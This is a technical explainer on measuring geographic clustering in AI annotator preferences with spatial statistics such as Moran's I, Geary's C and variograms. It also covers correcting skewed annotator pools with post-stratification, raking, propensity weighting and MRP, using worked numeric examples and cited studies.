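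Ben-David (2026), in *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response*, used residuals in this way to study which US neighbourhoods fail to mail back census forms. With 25 predictors in the model, the residuals in 71,076 census tracts still had a Moran's I of 0.399, so adjoining tracts resembled each other in ways the predictors did not explain. Models that allowed neighbouring tracts to have correlated errors reduced Moran's I to about −0.04.

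An annotator pool can be biased even when the residuals show no regional pattern. Suppose people with less education prefer direct answers and are concentrated in some regions. A model that includes education could remove the regional pattern from the residuals, but a pool that missed those regions would still understate support for direct answers. Raw shares are therefore better for identifying whose preferences are missing, while residuals are better for investigating why preferences differ. The analyst can also calculate residuals from the reward model itself. If its errors cluster geographically, it probably gets preferences wrong in a block of neighbouring countries.

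### Moran's I for the six regions

A spatial weights matrix lists a weight w for every pair of regions. In the example, adjacent regions get a weight of 1 and all other pairs get 0. Moran's I is then

I = (n / S₀) × (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zᵢ zⱼ) / (Σᵢ zᵢ²)

where n is the number of regions, S₀ is the sum of all the weights, and z is a region's share minus the average share. The product of two neighbours' deviations is positive if both are above average or both are below it, and negative if they fall on opposite sides.

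| Neighbours | Deviations from 0.55 | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.15 and 0.13 | +0.0195 |
| B and C | 0.13 and 0.07 | +0.0091 |
| C and D | 0.07 and −0.07 | −0.0049 |
| D and E | −0.07 and −0.13 | +0.0091 |
| E and F | −0.13 and −0.15 | +0.0195 |
| Total | | +0.0523 |

The formula counts each pair twice, once in each direction, so the double sum is 0.1046 and S₀ is 10. The squared deviations add up to 0.0886. Moran's I is therefore (6/10) × (0.1046/0.0886), or about 0.71.

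Unlike a correlation coefficient, I doesn't always run from −1 to +1, because its limits depend on the map (*Measuring the spatial balance of a sample*, 2017). On this map, it can range from about −1.08 to 0.75, depending on the regions' shares, so 0.71 is close to the maximum.

If location makes no difference, the expected value of Moran's I is −1/(n − 1), not zero, where n is the number of regions. For six regions, that is −0.20. The value is negative because deviations from the mean add up to zero. If one region is above the mean, the other five must average slightly below the overall mean, and its neighbours come from those five. With 100 regions, the expected value is −0.01, which is close enough to zero that it hardly matters.

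### Shuffling the map

A permutation test shows whether 0.71 is surprisingly high. It reassigns the six shares to the regions in every possible order and recalculates I each time. There are 720 orders, and 8 of them, including the real one, give an I of at least 0.71. The p-value is therefore 8/720, or about 0.011.

Listing every order soon becomes impossible, since 20 regions can be arranged in more than two billion billion ways. Analysts take a random sample of R shuffles, count how many (m) score at least as high as the real map, and calculate p = (m + 1)/(R + 1). With the usual 999 shuffles, the p-value can't be lower than 0.001. Anselin (2020) warns in *Global Spatial Autocorrelation (1)* that a p-value of 0.001 from 999 shuffles isn't necessarily stronger evidence than 0.01 from 99, because in both cases no shuffled map scored as high as the real one.

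Having too few regions is a more serious limit. Among the five countries in Community Alignment, only France and Italy are neighbours, so Moran's I depends on that one pair. When a permutation test shuffles the countries' values, each of the ten possible pairs is equally likely to land on France and Italy. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset contains.

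A low p-value is evidence of clustering but doesn't identify its cause. The textbook chapter *Moran's I* distinguishes true contagion, in which neighbours influence each other, from apparent contagion, in which they merely have similar conditions. Both can produce the same map. In preference data, clustering can also arise because one vendor recruited in several neighbouring countries and gave everyone the same instructions.

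### Twenty annotators in region F

The value of 0.71 comes from the true shares, which an analyst wouldn't know. Region F has only 20 annotators, so the share observed there has a standard error of √(0.40 × 0.60/20), or about 0.11. For region A, with 400 annotators, it is about 0.02.

We would expect 8 of the 20 annotators in F to choose the direct answer, but 12 or more would do so by chance about 6% of the time. If 12 do, F's observed share is 0.60 instead of 0.40. If the other regions' shares are exactly right, these four extra choices lower I to 0.49 and raise the p-value to 0.044, which weakens the evidence of clustering from fairly strong to borderline.

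Real datasets have regions this small. Outside the United States and Britain, PRISM has about 22 participants per country. If each made one comparison, a typical country's share would be about as uncertain as F's.

Sampling errors in different regions are usually independent, so they tend to hide real clustering. In an example from *Taking advantage of sampling designs in Bayesian spatial small area survey studies* (2021), the true map had a Moran's I of 0.202, but estimates made separately for each area showed less clustering. A model that shared information between neighbouring areas gave an I nearly twice as high as the separate estimates did, and much closer to the true value.

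But such a model makes neighbours more alike by design, so we can't simply run a permutation test on its estimates. *Specialized Moran Scatter Plots* warns against testing smoothed rates for this reason and describes an alternative, which Assunção and Reis proposed in 1999. It doesn't smooth the rates but standardises them:

z = (r − β) / √(α + β/P)

Here r is a region's rate, β is the overall rate, P is the number of people in the region, and α is an estimate of the real variance between regions. A rate based on fewer people has a larger divisor, so an extreme value counts for less. The term β/P suits rare events, but for preference shares near one half, the sampling variance is closer to β(1 − β)/P. With that change, the divisor would be about 0.13 for region F and 0.08 for region A.

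This correction often makes little difference. For disability rates in the municipalities of Oaxaca, Mexico, it changed I only from 0.265 to 0.268. It could matter more in preference data, because a typical country has far fewer annotators than most municipalities have residents.

### Geary's C, local indicators and the variogram

Moran's I compares neighbours with the overall average. Geary's C compares them directly with each other:

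C = ((n − 1) / (2S₀)) × (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²) / (Σᵢ zᵢ²)

A Geary's C near 1 means no autocorrelation, and lower values mean that neighbours are alike. In the example, Geary's C is about 0.16. The border between C and D, where support for the direct answer drops most, accounts for 71% of the squared differences. Geary's C is therefore useful for studying sharp breaks between neighbours. For a general measure of clustering, the choice between Geary's C and Moran's I seldom matters much. Amgalan, Mujica-Parodi and Skiena (2020), in *Fast Spatial Autocorrelation*, calculated both for 47 characteristics of US counties and found a correlation of −0.92 between them. The correlation is negative because clustering raises Moran's I and lowers Geary's C.

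Neither number shows where the clustering is. For that, Anselin (1995), in *Local Indicators of Spatial Association*, introduced a family of statistics that each describe the surroundings of one place and add up to something proportional to a global measure. The local version of Moran's I is

Iᵢ = (zᵢ / m₂) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ

where m₂ is the average squared deviation. From A to F, the values are 1.32, 1.94, 0.28, 0.28, 1.94 and 1.32. They add up to 7.08, and dividing by S₀, which is 10, gives the global figure of 0.71 again. The map thus has a cluster of high shares around A and B, a cluster of low shares around E and F, and a transition in the middle.

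Local indicators can also identify spatial outliers, places that differ from their neighbours. The Netherlands might be one in the survey about using AI for emotional support.

They are most useful on large maps with a lot of variation that one number can't show. Anselin cites a study of the 1930 German election in which Moran's I was highly significant across 921 districts, although some parts of the country had no clustering.

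On small maps, local indicators can reveal very little. The usual test holds one region's value fixed and shuffles the others. Region B's two neighbours have the highest scores among the other regions, but only ten pairs are possible, so its p-value is 0.1. No other region has a lower one. Larger maps can produce more false positives because each region gets its own test. If we tested all 38 countries where PRISM's participants lived, we would expect about two false positives at the 5% level. PySAL's *Local Spatial Autocorrelation with Moran’s I_i* describes two remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0013 here, and a more flexible method limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results.

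The variogram shows how similarity changes with distance. For each distance, the analyst averages the squared difference between all pairs of places that far apart:

| Steps apart | Average squared difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.090 |

The curve often rises and then levels off at a value called the sill. The distance at which it levels off is called the range. When two places are farther apart than the range, knowing one's value doesn't help predict the other's. In this example the curve never levels off, which suggests a trend across the whole map rather than a resemblance that fades after a few steps.

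The variogram is the best of these tools for deciding how far apart annotators must be to count as independent. It can also provide the correlation ρ(d) for the distance-based design effect and show how wide a block of regions to hold out when testing a reward model. But it needs many pairs of annotators at every distance, preferably with locations recorded more precisely than by country.

It would also be hard to read if applied to individual choices. If the choices of two people from the same country were as weakly correlated as their ratings of offensive comments (about 0.036), the curve would start at about 96% of its final height, and any geographic pattern would appear only in the remaining 4%.

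### Which regions are neighbours?

Shared borders are the most common definition of neighbours, but they work poorly for a map of countries. Japan, Australia and New Zealand have no land borders, so they would have no neighbours. South Korea's only land border is with North Korea, which supplies no annotators. Two alternatives are to count every country within a fixed distance or to count each country's k nearest countries. The second guarantees that every country has neighbours, though New Zealand's might still be thousands of kilometres away.

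Scaling the weights also affects I. Analysts usually scale each region's weights to add up to 1. In the six-region example, this raises I from 0.71 to 0.81 because A and F have only one neighbour each, which now gets the full weight. *RESAPLE* (2026) describes this as a general edge effect of such scaling. The evidence for clustering is no stronger, because the same 8 of the 720 orders give an I at least as high as the real one.

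A lower I can come with stronger evidence of spatial autocorrelation. If we also count regions two steps apart as neighbours, I falls to 0.41, but only the real order and its mirror image now give a value that high, so the p-value falls from 0.011 to 0.003. *Moran's I* reports a similar result for incomes in Chicago, where I is 0.601 if neighbours are areas that touch and 0.472 if they are the eight nearest areas. The 0.472 is 9.46 standard deviations from the value expected by chance, compared with 8.82 for the 0.601.

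Values of I are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same weights. For this reason, *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) used the same 200-kilometre limit in all its simulations. Widening the neighbourhood can also hide a pattern. In *Detecting Outbreaks Using a Latent Field* (2024), clustering was clear among immediate neighbours but indistinguishable from chance once neighbours of neighbours were included.

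We can also fill the weights matrix with a measure of how closely two countries' languages are related and use the same formula. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) compared geographic and linguistic nearness on the scales of traditional and survival values that the YouGov survey also used. Countries that were close on the map or in language tended to have similar traditional values. For survival values, the evidence was strong for language but inconclusive for geography.

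Vinciotti, De Benedictis and Wit (2023), in *Joint modelling of national cultures accounting for within and between-country heterogeneity*, studied how answers to ten survey questions were connected in each of 84 countries, such as whether people who accept abortion also tend to accept homosexuality. These connections were more alike in countries that were close together, were on the same continent or shared a primary language. The United States and New Zealand had similar connections despite the distance between them.

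Neither study measured preferences about AI answers, but both suggest that a matrix based only on borders would miss some of the similarity between countries. A reasonable approach is to choose one geographic and one linguistic matrix in advance and report the results for both. Trying a dozen matrices and reporting only the strongest result would make false positives much more likely. A third matrix could connect countries that share a vendor. If clustering were strong among those countries but weak among geographic neighbours, the vendor's instructions would be a more likely explanation than local taste.

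### Countries or smaller units?

The result also depends on where the boundaries lie, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Merging regions can remove the evidence of clustering even though nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose an analyst receives the six-region data with the regions merged in pairs. The shares are now 0.69 for A and B, 0.55 for C and D, and 0.41 for E and F. Moran's I is zero because the middle region is exactly average. Two of the six possible orders give this result and the other four give a lower one, so the p-value is 0.33. If the data came as two halves, Moran's I would be −1 for any two unequal shares.

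According to the handbook of INSEE, France's statistics office, boundaries that don't fit the phenomenon can make spatial links look stronger or weaker than they are. National borders are convenient for preference data because datasets report countries, but they may not fit well. If people in northern and southern India prefer different answers, a national average hides that difference, and India might look similar to a country where nearly everyone's preferences fall in the middle.

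Smaller units would reveal such differences but leave fewer annotators in each. If we divided a PRISM country with 22 participants into five districts, each would have four or five people, and most of the variation on the map would be noise. A compromise is to repeat the analysis at two or three scales and trust a pattern more if it appears in all of them.

Moran's I also gives every unit the same importance in the average, whatever its population. India and New Zealand each count as one country, so the statistic describes the pattern across countries, not the distribution of preferences across people. A strong pattern among countries with small populations might affect few members of the target population.

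### Galton's problem

An analyst who finds that preferences cluster will probably want to explain why, for instance by checking whether people in richer countries prefer more direct answers. Data from 38 countries may not provide 38 separate tests of this idea. Francis Galton raised this problem in the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared marriage customs across societies. Societies may share a custom because they inherited it from common ancestors or borrowed it from each other, in which case they aren't independent cases.

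Claessens and colleagues measured how misleading this can be by simulating pairs of unrelated characteristics for 236 nations and testing for a relationship between them. An ordinary regression should give a false positive about 5% of the time. The rate was as high as 77% when both characteristics were strongly clustered on the map, and 36% when the clustering followed language families instead.

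Simple corrections helped only partly. Under strong geographic clustering, comparing countries only with others on the same continent still gave 35% false positives, and a model in which countries' similarity declines with distance gave 23%. When clustering followed language, a model based on linguistic similarity eliminated the false positives, while controlling for continent did little. The right correction therefore depends on whether the clustering follows geography or language.

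The researchers also reanalysed 12 published relationships between national characteristics. After they allowed for geography and language, 6 were compatible with no relationship. One reason is that nearby countries can be near-duplicates. In one of these datasets, the estimated spatial correlation in traditional values was 0.96 at 1,000 kilometres.

Moran's I measures the dependence between regions that underlies Galton's problem, so the problem doesn't invalidate it. The problem arises when someone compares the map of preferences with another map, such as income. Shuffling the regions is then the wrong test, as it was for literacy and desertion in France. Arthur recommends his alternative, which preserves the clustering, only when Moran's I is below about 0.7. On more strongly clustered maps, it also produces false positives.

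The same dependence affects which countries a developer should add to an annotator pool. If annotators in Germany already supply thousands of comparisons, the developer would probably learn less about how preferences vary around the world by recruiting in Austria than by recruiting in Indonesia or Nigeria. Anthropologists used similar reasoning when they compiled a standard sample of 186 cultures, chosen to avoid including closely related ones.

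## Have spatial methods revealed hidden regional skews?

Spatial methods have not so far revealed hidden regional skews in preference data. No published study appears to have mapped annotators' choices between AI answers and tested whether neighbouring places agree, or to have run such a test on a reward model's errors. Researchers have found spatial clustering in related data, including ratings of city streets, the errors of AI classifiers, policy rhetoric and the return of census forms. The public preference datasets cover too few places, or too few people in each, to support such a test.

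### Maps of what people judged

In *Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT*, 13 residents of Helsinki, 11 non-residents and GPT-4 rated the visual appeal of more than 1,800 street images. Moran's I was 0.26 for the residents' ratings and 0.39 for the non-residents', so nearby streets tended to get similar ratings. The paper suggests that residents' memories of particular streets made their ratings more varied. But each image had only about five or six ratings from each group, so part of the difference between the groups could be noise.

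The disagreements between GPT-4 and the participants also clustered. GPT-4 rated green suburbs higher than people did and the dense centre lower. Moran's I for the disagreements was 0.06 to 0.08 when researchers asked GPT-4 only for an overall rating, and 0.19 to 0.23 when they gave it a list of criteria, such as tree cover and pavement features. The model and the images were the same, so the change of instructions alone made the geographic pattern much stronger. A vendor's instruction sheet might have a similar effect on human annotators.

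Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Locating*, tested "decision models", which are closer to reward models. These models assign a probability to each of several possible labels instead of writing text, and developers use them as classifiers and evaluators. On everyday photographs, the open-weight decision models were more accurate than models trained for the task, but their errors were more clustered on the map. All six decision models also rated residents of places with worse socio-economic conditions lower on traits such as intelligence and morality.

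A method from this study would be useful for mapping a reward model's errors. Some clustering scores are high for a model that is wrong almost everywhere, even if its errors have no geographic pattern. Wongso and colleagues therefore shuffled each model's errors among the locations, recalculated the score and subtracted the result from the original score.

Both studies mapped the places being judged. Applying the same analysis to preference data could show whether a reward model scores answers about Lagos inaccurately, but not whether annotators in Lagos prefer different answers.

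Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, come closer to the design needed. They showed 1,000 people in Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria, Singapore and California pairs of street images from a common set of 400, and asked which looked safer, livelier or more beautiful, among other qualities. The scores varied only slightly with where participants lived, and much more with where the images were taken.

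Familiarity also affected the ratings. Participants in Santiago rated the other cities 0.48 standard deviations more beautiful than their own, on average, while those around Amsterdam mostly favoured Amsterdam. Assigning local content to local annotators would mix this effect with any general difference in taste. Quintana and colleagues didn't test for spatial autocorrelation among participants, and five distant places would have been too few to do so.

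### Rhetoric and survey answers in Europe

A 2026 study of Europe did map people's own countries. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, examined 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI regulation. The companies, public bodies, campaign groups and citizens behind them had also answered survey questions about their concerns. A Qwen model scored how much concern each written text expressed about safety, rights and explainability. The researchers then averaged the text scores and the survey answers by country and calculated Moran's I across 23 countries:

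| Measure | Moran's I | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Concern in the text, scored by AI | 0.446 | 0.009 |
| Concern reported in the survey | 0.096 | 0.240 |
| Text score minus survey score | 0.347 | 0.036 |

The text scores clustered clearly, but the survey answers from the same respondents didn't. Qwen was almost perfectly consistent when it scored the texts five times, yet its scores barely correlated with the survey answers (0.03 to 0.18). An AI judge used in place of annotators could therefore produce labels with a regional pattern that people's own answers lack, and repeating the labelling would not expose the problem.

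The contrast between the first two rows is weaker than it looks. The p-values imply that chance alone would give I a standard deviation of about 0.2 on this map, so the survey answers could be moderately clustered and still produce an I of 0.096. Many of the national averages are also unreliable because they come from few submissions. The five Eastern European countries contributed only 13 in total. The result for the difference between text and survey is no longer significant after correcting for testing three measures, and its p-value rises to 0.060 without the countries that had fewer than five respondents.

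The choice of neighbours is also questionable. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina counted countries as neighbours only if they share a land border, and dropped Britain and Ireland for having no neighbours, although the two border each other.

A country's average also depends on which organisations responded. Business associations expressed much more concern in their texts than in the survey, while public authorities did the reverse. If neighbouring countries had a similar mix of organisations, their averages would be alike even without a shared national outlook. Annotator pools could also give a false impression of national outlooks if, say, one country supplied mostly programmers and another mostly students.

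### Who takes part

Participation can cluster geographically even after an analyst accounts for demographics, as Ben-David found for the return of US census forms. Further tests suggested that this happened because neighbouring areas shared unmeasured conditions, not because people copied their neighbours. Home values in neighbouring tracts also helped to predict whether people returned the form, while home values in the tract itself had a negligible effect.

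Ben-David then tested how well the models predicted non-return rates in tracts left out of the data. When the omitted tracts were scattered across the map, allowing for correlated errors between neighbours cut the typical error from 5.0 to 3.9 percentage points. When whole regions were left out, it cut the error only from 5.2 to 5.0 points. A spatial model of preferences might likewise fill small gaps between well-covered places but improve predictions little in a large region without annotators.

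Returning a census form is very different from signing up for paid online work. In *Understanding Geographic Bias in Crowd Systems*, Thebault-Spieker (2017) studied a group closer to paid annotators, workers on the odd-jobs platform TaskRabbit in and around Chicago. Very few of the participating workers lived in low-income areas, and only one lived on the city's poorer South Side. TaskRabbit jobs required travel, so the pattern may be weaker among annotators who work online, but it shows how a sample from one metropolitan area can miss a large part of it.

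Developers could check a sample for regional skew without knowing anyone's preferences. *Measuring the spatial balance of a sample* applies Moran's I to a variable that is 1 for everyone in the sample and 0 for everyone else. The result is positive when the sample is bunched together and negative when it is well spread out.

### What existing data can detect

*Testing for Network and Spatial Autocorrelation* (2017) notes that the permutation test for Moran's I is valid even in small samples. Validity limits false positives, but the test can still miss real clustering most of the time.

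Community Alignment has only five countries, whose values can be arranged in 120 ways. A test based on distances instead of borders could give a p-value as low as 1/120, or about 0.008. To reach 0.05, the observed arrangement would have to be among the six most clustered. France and Italy would still dominate the result.

PRISM has more countries, but only about 22 participants per country outside the United States and Britain. To see what this means for the test, let ρ be the intraclass correlation of choices by country, and k the number of annotators in each country. The fraction of the variation on the map that is real, rather than sampling noise, is

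reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Noise that is independent between countries shrinks Moran's I to roughly this fraction of its true value. Suppose ρ is 0.02, meaning a typical country's share lies about 7 percentage points from the average. With 22 annotators per country, the reliability is 0.31, so a true I of 0.5 would appear as about 0.16. If each country had four neighbours, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the clustering slightly less than half the time. If ρ were only 0.003, roughly the share of variance that cultural zones explain in PRISM, the test would detect it about 13% of the time.

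Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that everyone judged the same pair. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this freedom limits statistical power. One group of nearly identical prompts, "Does God exist?", included only 14 people with a stated religious position.

Unequal sample sizes are a further problem. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports that common measures of spatial autocorrelation treat every area's estimate as equally certain, which biases the result when some estimates are less certain than others. In PRISM, a preference share from Portugal's 7 participants would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points, compared with under 3 points for the United States.

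Maps don't help much either. Mason and colleagues hid digits in patterns of coloured dots and asked 137 people to find them. With the colouring used on ordinary statistical maps, people saw the digits about equally often however uncertain the underlying values were. When each dot showed a range of plausible values, uncertainty was more likely to hide the digits. A conventional map of preferences by country could therefore look convincing even if its pattern were mostly noise.

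*WildChat* (2024), a large dataset of conversations with ChatGPT, includes the state as well as the country inferred from each user's IP address. Users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. *WildFeedback* (2024) built preference data from the feedback users gave during these conversations. Researchers could compare preferences between states if they could match the *WildFeedback* examples to the original *WildChat* records.

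Such a comparison would need a lot of caution. The automatic classifier in *WildFeedback* found only 48% of the messages in which users expressed dissatisfaction. If it missed more complaints in some dialects or languages, that alone would create regional differences. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge, irregular spikes in later WildChat traffic and restricted its analysis to conversations before September 2024. Users also chose their own prompts, and an IP address can give the wrong location.

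Privacy is another obstacle. *WildChat* replaced IP addresses with hashes, but warns that researchers might still use these and browser details to link one user's conversations. Totals for each area would be safer and are all that Moran's I requires.

### Patterns that only look regional

Even a dataset with enough people in enough places could mislead. Several features of data collection vary by place and can make neighbouring regions look alike:

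| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Vendor or office instructions | Compare two vendors in the same place, and one vendor across several places |
| Task routing | Assign comparisons at random, or analyse only those judged in every place |
| Language | Have bilingual annotators judge the same pairs in both languages |
| Prompt topic | Use shared prompts, or compare regions within each topic |
| Time of collection | Collect in every place during the same weeks, and repeat some comparisons later |

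The published HelpSteer3 data can't fully separate the effects of vendor, language and type of task. Studies in which different groups judge the same items avoid some of this confounding. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), one group of annotators in India and another in Nigeria judged every set of stories, so differences in content can't explain disagreements between the groups. But each set got only one judgment from each group, which makes it hard to tell a national difference from a personal one.

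Differences in when data was collected can be mistaken for regional differences. PRISM's participants held their conversations between 22 November and 22 December 2023, and Kirk and colleagues report that this affected the topics, which included Christmas and the Israel–Palestine conflict. If a project collected data from one region in November and from another in January, the news might explain a difference between them. Working conditions can also change over time. If Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are right that stress affects what annotators reward, a difficult month at one office could look like a local preference.

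Some of these causes may also be clustered, for instance if vendors recruit in adjoining countries, so their maps could match the map of preferences by chance. For this reason, *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2021) checks whether both the outcome and the suspected cause are autocorrelated. Comparing two vendors within the same places is a more direct test of vendor effects.

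### The smallest useful study

The United States is a practical place to start. It supplies more annotators than any other country to most of the documented pools for general English-language data, and even Prolific's representative US samples aren't matched by state. Studying one country also holds the language constant. Based on the calculations above, a minimal design might look like this:

| Element | Specification |
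|---|---|
| Places | 40 areas, made from the 48 adjoining states by merging the least populous with a neighbour |
| Annotators | 50 residents per area, 25 from each of two vendors (2,000 in total) |
| Shared comparisons | 20 pairs of a direct and a hedged answer, and 10 pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct |
| Neighbours | Areas that share a border, fixed before data collection |
| Main test | One permutation test of Moran's I on each area's share of direct choices |
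| Fields for each choice | Annotator code, area of residence, work site, vendor, instruction version, pair, display order, time and choice |
| Fields for each annotator | Age, education, first language and years lived in the area |

With about four neighbours per area, I would need to exceed roughly 0.16 to be significant at the 5% level. The number of annotators needed depends on how much the areas differ. For a single pair of answers, detecting a true I of 0.5 about 80% of the time would take:

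| Typical gap between an area and the average | Annotators per area | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percentage points | 50 | 2,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 100 | 4,000 |
| 3.5 percentage points | 200 | 8,000 |

Asking everyone to judge 20 similar pairs reduces these numbers considerably, because averaging removes much of the randomness in each person's choices. If the correlation between one person's choices is 0.09, the higher of the two estimates from PRISM-X, 50 annotators per area would be nearly enough to detect gaps of 2.5 points. This assumes that the preference for directness within an area is similar across the 20 pairs. If it varies a lot between prompts, the study would need more people.

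With two vendors, an analyst can separate local taste from local instructions by comparing the choices of one vendor's annotators in each area with those of the other vendor's annotators in neighbouring areas. Clustering that persists in this comparison can't come from instructions that only one vendor's offices share. The 10 pairs with a correct answer provide another check, since clustering there would suggest differences in attention or expertise rather than taste.

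At PRISM's rate of £9 an hour, paying each participant for an hour would cost £18,000 before platform fees, though US annotators might expect more. Finding 50 people in every area would probably be harder than paying them. Prolific had about 38,000 eligible US workers in 2023, so if they were spread across states in proportion to population, fewer than 70 would have been in Wyoming.

A finding of no clustering would apply only to directness in the United States. Preferences might still cluster on more divisive subjects, or within India or Nigeria, where the same design would need vendors with wide local recruitment. If the study did find clustering, a developer would still need to count its own annotators in each of the 40 areas and calculate the covariance between over-recruitment and preference to find out whether its reward model was skewed.

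## How do survey weights correct a skewed pool of annotators?

Survey weights make annotators from under-represented groups count more and those from over-represented groups count less. If annotators have the same preferences as other people in their group, this removes the bias, but it usually makes the estimate less precise. In tests on online surveys, weights based on region, age and other basic demographics have often left much of the error uncorrected.

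### Post-stratification

Post-stratification divides annotators into groups called cells, such as regions, and gives everyone in a cell the weight

ω = P / S

where P is the cell's share of the target population and S is its share of the annotators. This is the reciprocal of the over-recruitment ratio from the earlier calculation of the error. The estimate is the weighted average Σωy / Σω, where y is 1 for an annotator who chose the direct answer and 0 for anyone else. In the six-region example, P is one sixth everywhere:

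| Region | Annotators | Weight | Annotators × weight | Share preferring the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.42 | 167 | 0.70 |
| B | 300 | 0.56 | 167 | 0.68 |
| C | 150 | 1.11 | 167 | 0.62 |
| D | 80 | 2.08 | 167 | 0.48 |
| E | 50 | 3.33 | 167 | 0.42 |
| F | 20 | 8.33 | 167 | 0.40 |

Weighting gives every region the same influence, so one annotator in region F counts as much as 20 in region A. The estimate moves from 0.644 to the true share, 0.55.

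Post-stratification requires a population count for every cell. These counts are easy to get for regions alone, but splitting each region by six age groups, three levels of education and two sexes would create 216 cells. The average cell would then contain fewer than five of the 1,000 annotators.

The weights also depend on the target population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) weighted a Prolific sample to match Americans who use AI assistants, not all American adults. AI assistant use rises with education and falls with age, so the two targets give different weights.

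Official figures for the same country can disagree. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared a million synthetic Korean profiles with official statistics by sex, age and province. The share of one group differed by 1.81 percentage points from the resident register for April 2026, but the largest difference from the 2024 census of Korean nationals, which leaves out those living abroad, was 0.56 points. Such discrepancies are small compared with the skew in most annotator pools.

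### Raking

Analysts often know how many people live in each region and how many have a degree, but not how many have a degree in each region. Raking needs only these separate totals, called margins. It adjusts the weights to match one margin, then the next, and repeats:

new weight = old weight × (target total for the category / current weighted total)

Suppose 720 of the 1,000 annotators have a degree, compared with 30% of the population. To keep the table small, we can merge the regions into two areas, each with half the population. The target totals are then 500 for each area, 300 for people with a degree and 700 for people without one.

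| Group | Annotators | Pass 1: region | Pass 1: education | Pass 2: region | Pass 2: education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C, degree | 600 | 353 | 141 | 126 | 124 |
| A–C, no degree | 250 | 147 | 417 | 374 | 377 |
| D–F, degree | 120 | 400 | 159 | 180 | 176 |
| D–F, no degree | 30 | 100 | 283 | 320 | 323 |

Correcting for education in the first pass disturbs the regional balance, leaving A–C with a total weight of 557. The second pass brings this to 501, and further passes would bring it to 500. The 30 people in D–F without a degree each end up with a weight of about 10.8.

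Raking can match every margin and still get the combinations wrong, because it preserves the pool's association between region and education. In this pool, degrees are more common among annotators in D–F (80%) than in A–C (71%), perhaps because few people without a degree speak fluent English in D–F. After raking, graduates still make up a larger share of D–F (35%) than of A–C (25%), even if the true shares are 20% in D–F and 40% in A–C.

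This does not bias the estimate if region and education each shift preferences by a fixed amount. But if having a degree raised support for the direct answer by 20 points in D–F and had no effect in A–C, the raked estimate would be about 1.5 points too high.

### Inverse-probability weighting

Another approach is to weight each person by the inverse of their probability of joining the pool:

ω = 1 / π

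If each region has a million residents, π is 1 in 2,500 in region A and 1 in 50,000 in region F. The weights again differ by a factor of 20, so when region is the only variable, this method is equivalent to post-stratification.

Nobody knows these probabilities for people who sign up to an online platform, so analysts have to estimate them. They combine the annotators with a reference sample that represents the population, and fit a model that predicts which of the two a person came from. The weight for someone with characteristics x is then proportional to

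P(reference sample | x) / P(annotator pool | x)

This version is often called propensity weighting. It can use many variables at once, including continuous ones such as hours spent online, but it needs individual records from a reference survey that asked the same questions. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) found no single US survey with all the variables they wanted, so they started with a large census survey and used a statistical model to fill in characteristics such as party and religion. Suitable records would probably be harder to find for a pool that spans dozens of countries.

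### Multilevel regression and post-stratification

Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) estimates the preference in every cell with a model and then averages the results by population share:

estimate = Σ P × θ, where logit(θ) = baseline + region effect + age effect + education effect

Here θ is the predicted share in a cell that prefers the direct answer, and logit(θ) is log(θ/(1 − θ)). The model assumes that the region effects come from a common distribution, so it pulls regions with little data towards the average. With region as the only variable, the result is roughly

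θ = λ × observed share + (1 − λ) × overall average

where λ is the variance between regions divided by the sum of that variance and the region's sampling variance. It is about 0.97 for A and 0.55 for F. If 8 of the 20 annotators in F chose the direct answer, the model would estimate the region's share at about 0.47 instead of 0.40.

If the model had the correct overall average and variance between regions, its estimate for the whole population would average 0.566, with a standard error of about 0.017. The post-stratification estimate averages 0.55, with a standard error of 0.025. MRP is therefore slightly biased but more precise. Pulling F's estimate towards those of its neighbours D and E, instead of towards the overall average, would probably reduce the bias.

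Like post-stratification, MRP needs the population of every cell, but it works better when cells have few annotators. The blog post *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018) argues that complex methods such as MRP help mainly because they let analysts adjust for more variables.

MRP needs a separate model for each survey question, which is why Mercer and colleagues left it out of their tests. A preference dataset can contain thousands of pairs of answers, and each pair is in effect a separate question. A single reward model that took the annotator's region as an input could in principle make the regional predictions for all of them.

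### How much precision weighting costs

Unequal weights make an estimate depend heavily on a few people. Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

effective n = (Σω)² / Σω² = n / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, CV² is 1.64, so the 1,000 annotators provide about as much precision as 379 equally weighted ones. The standard error rises from about 0.015 to 0.025, and more than half of the new sampling variance comes from the 20 annotators in F.

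The tradeoff between bias and standard error favors weighting here. Weighting reduces the typical total error, which is the square root of bias squared plus standard error squared, from 9.6 percentage points to 2.5.

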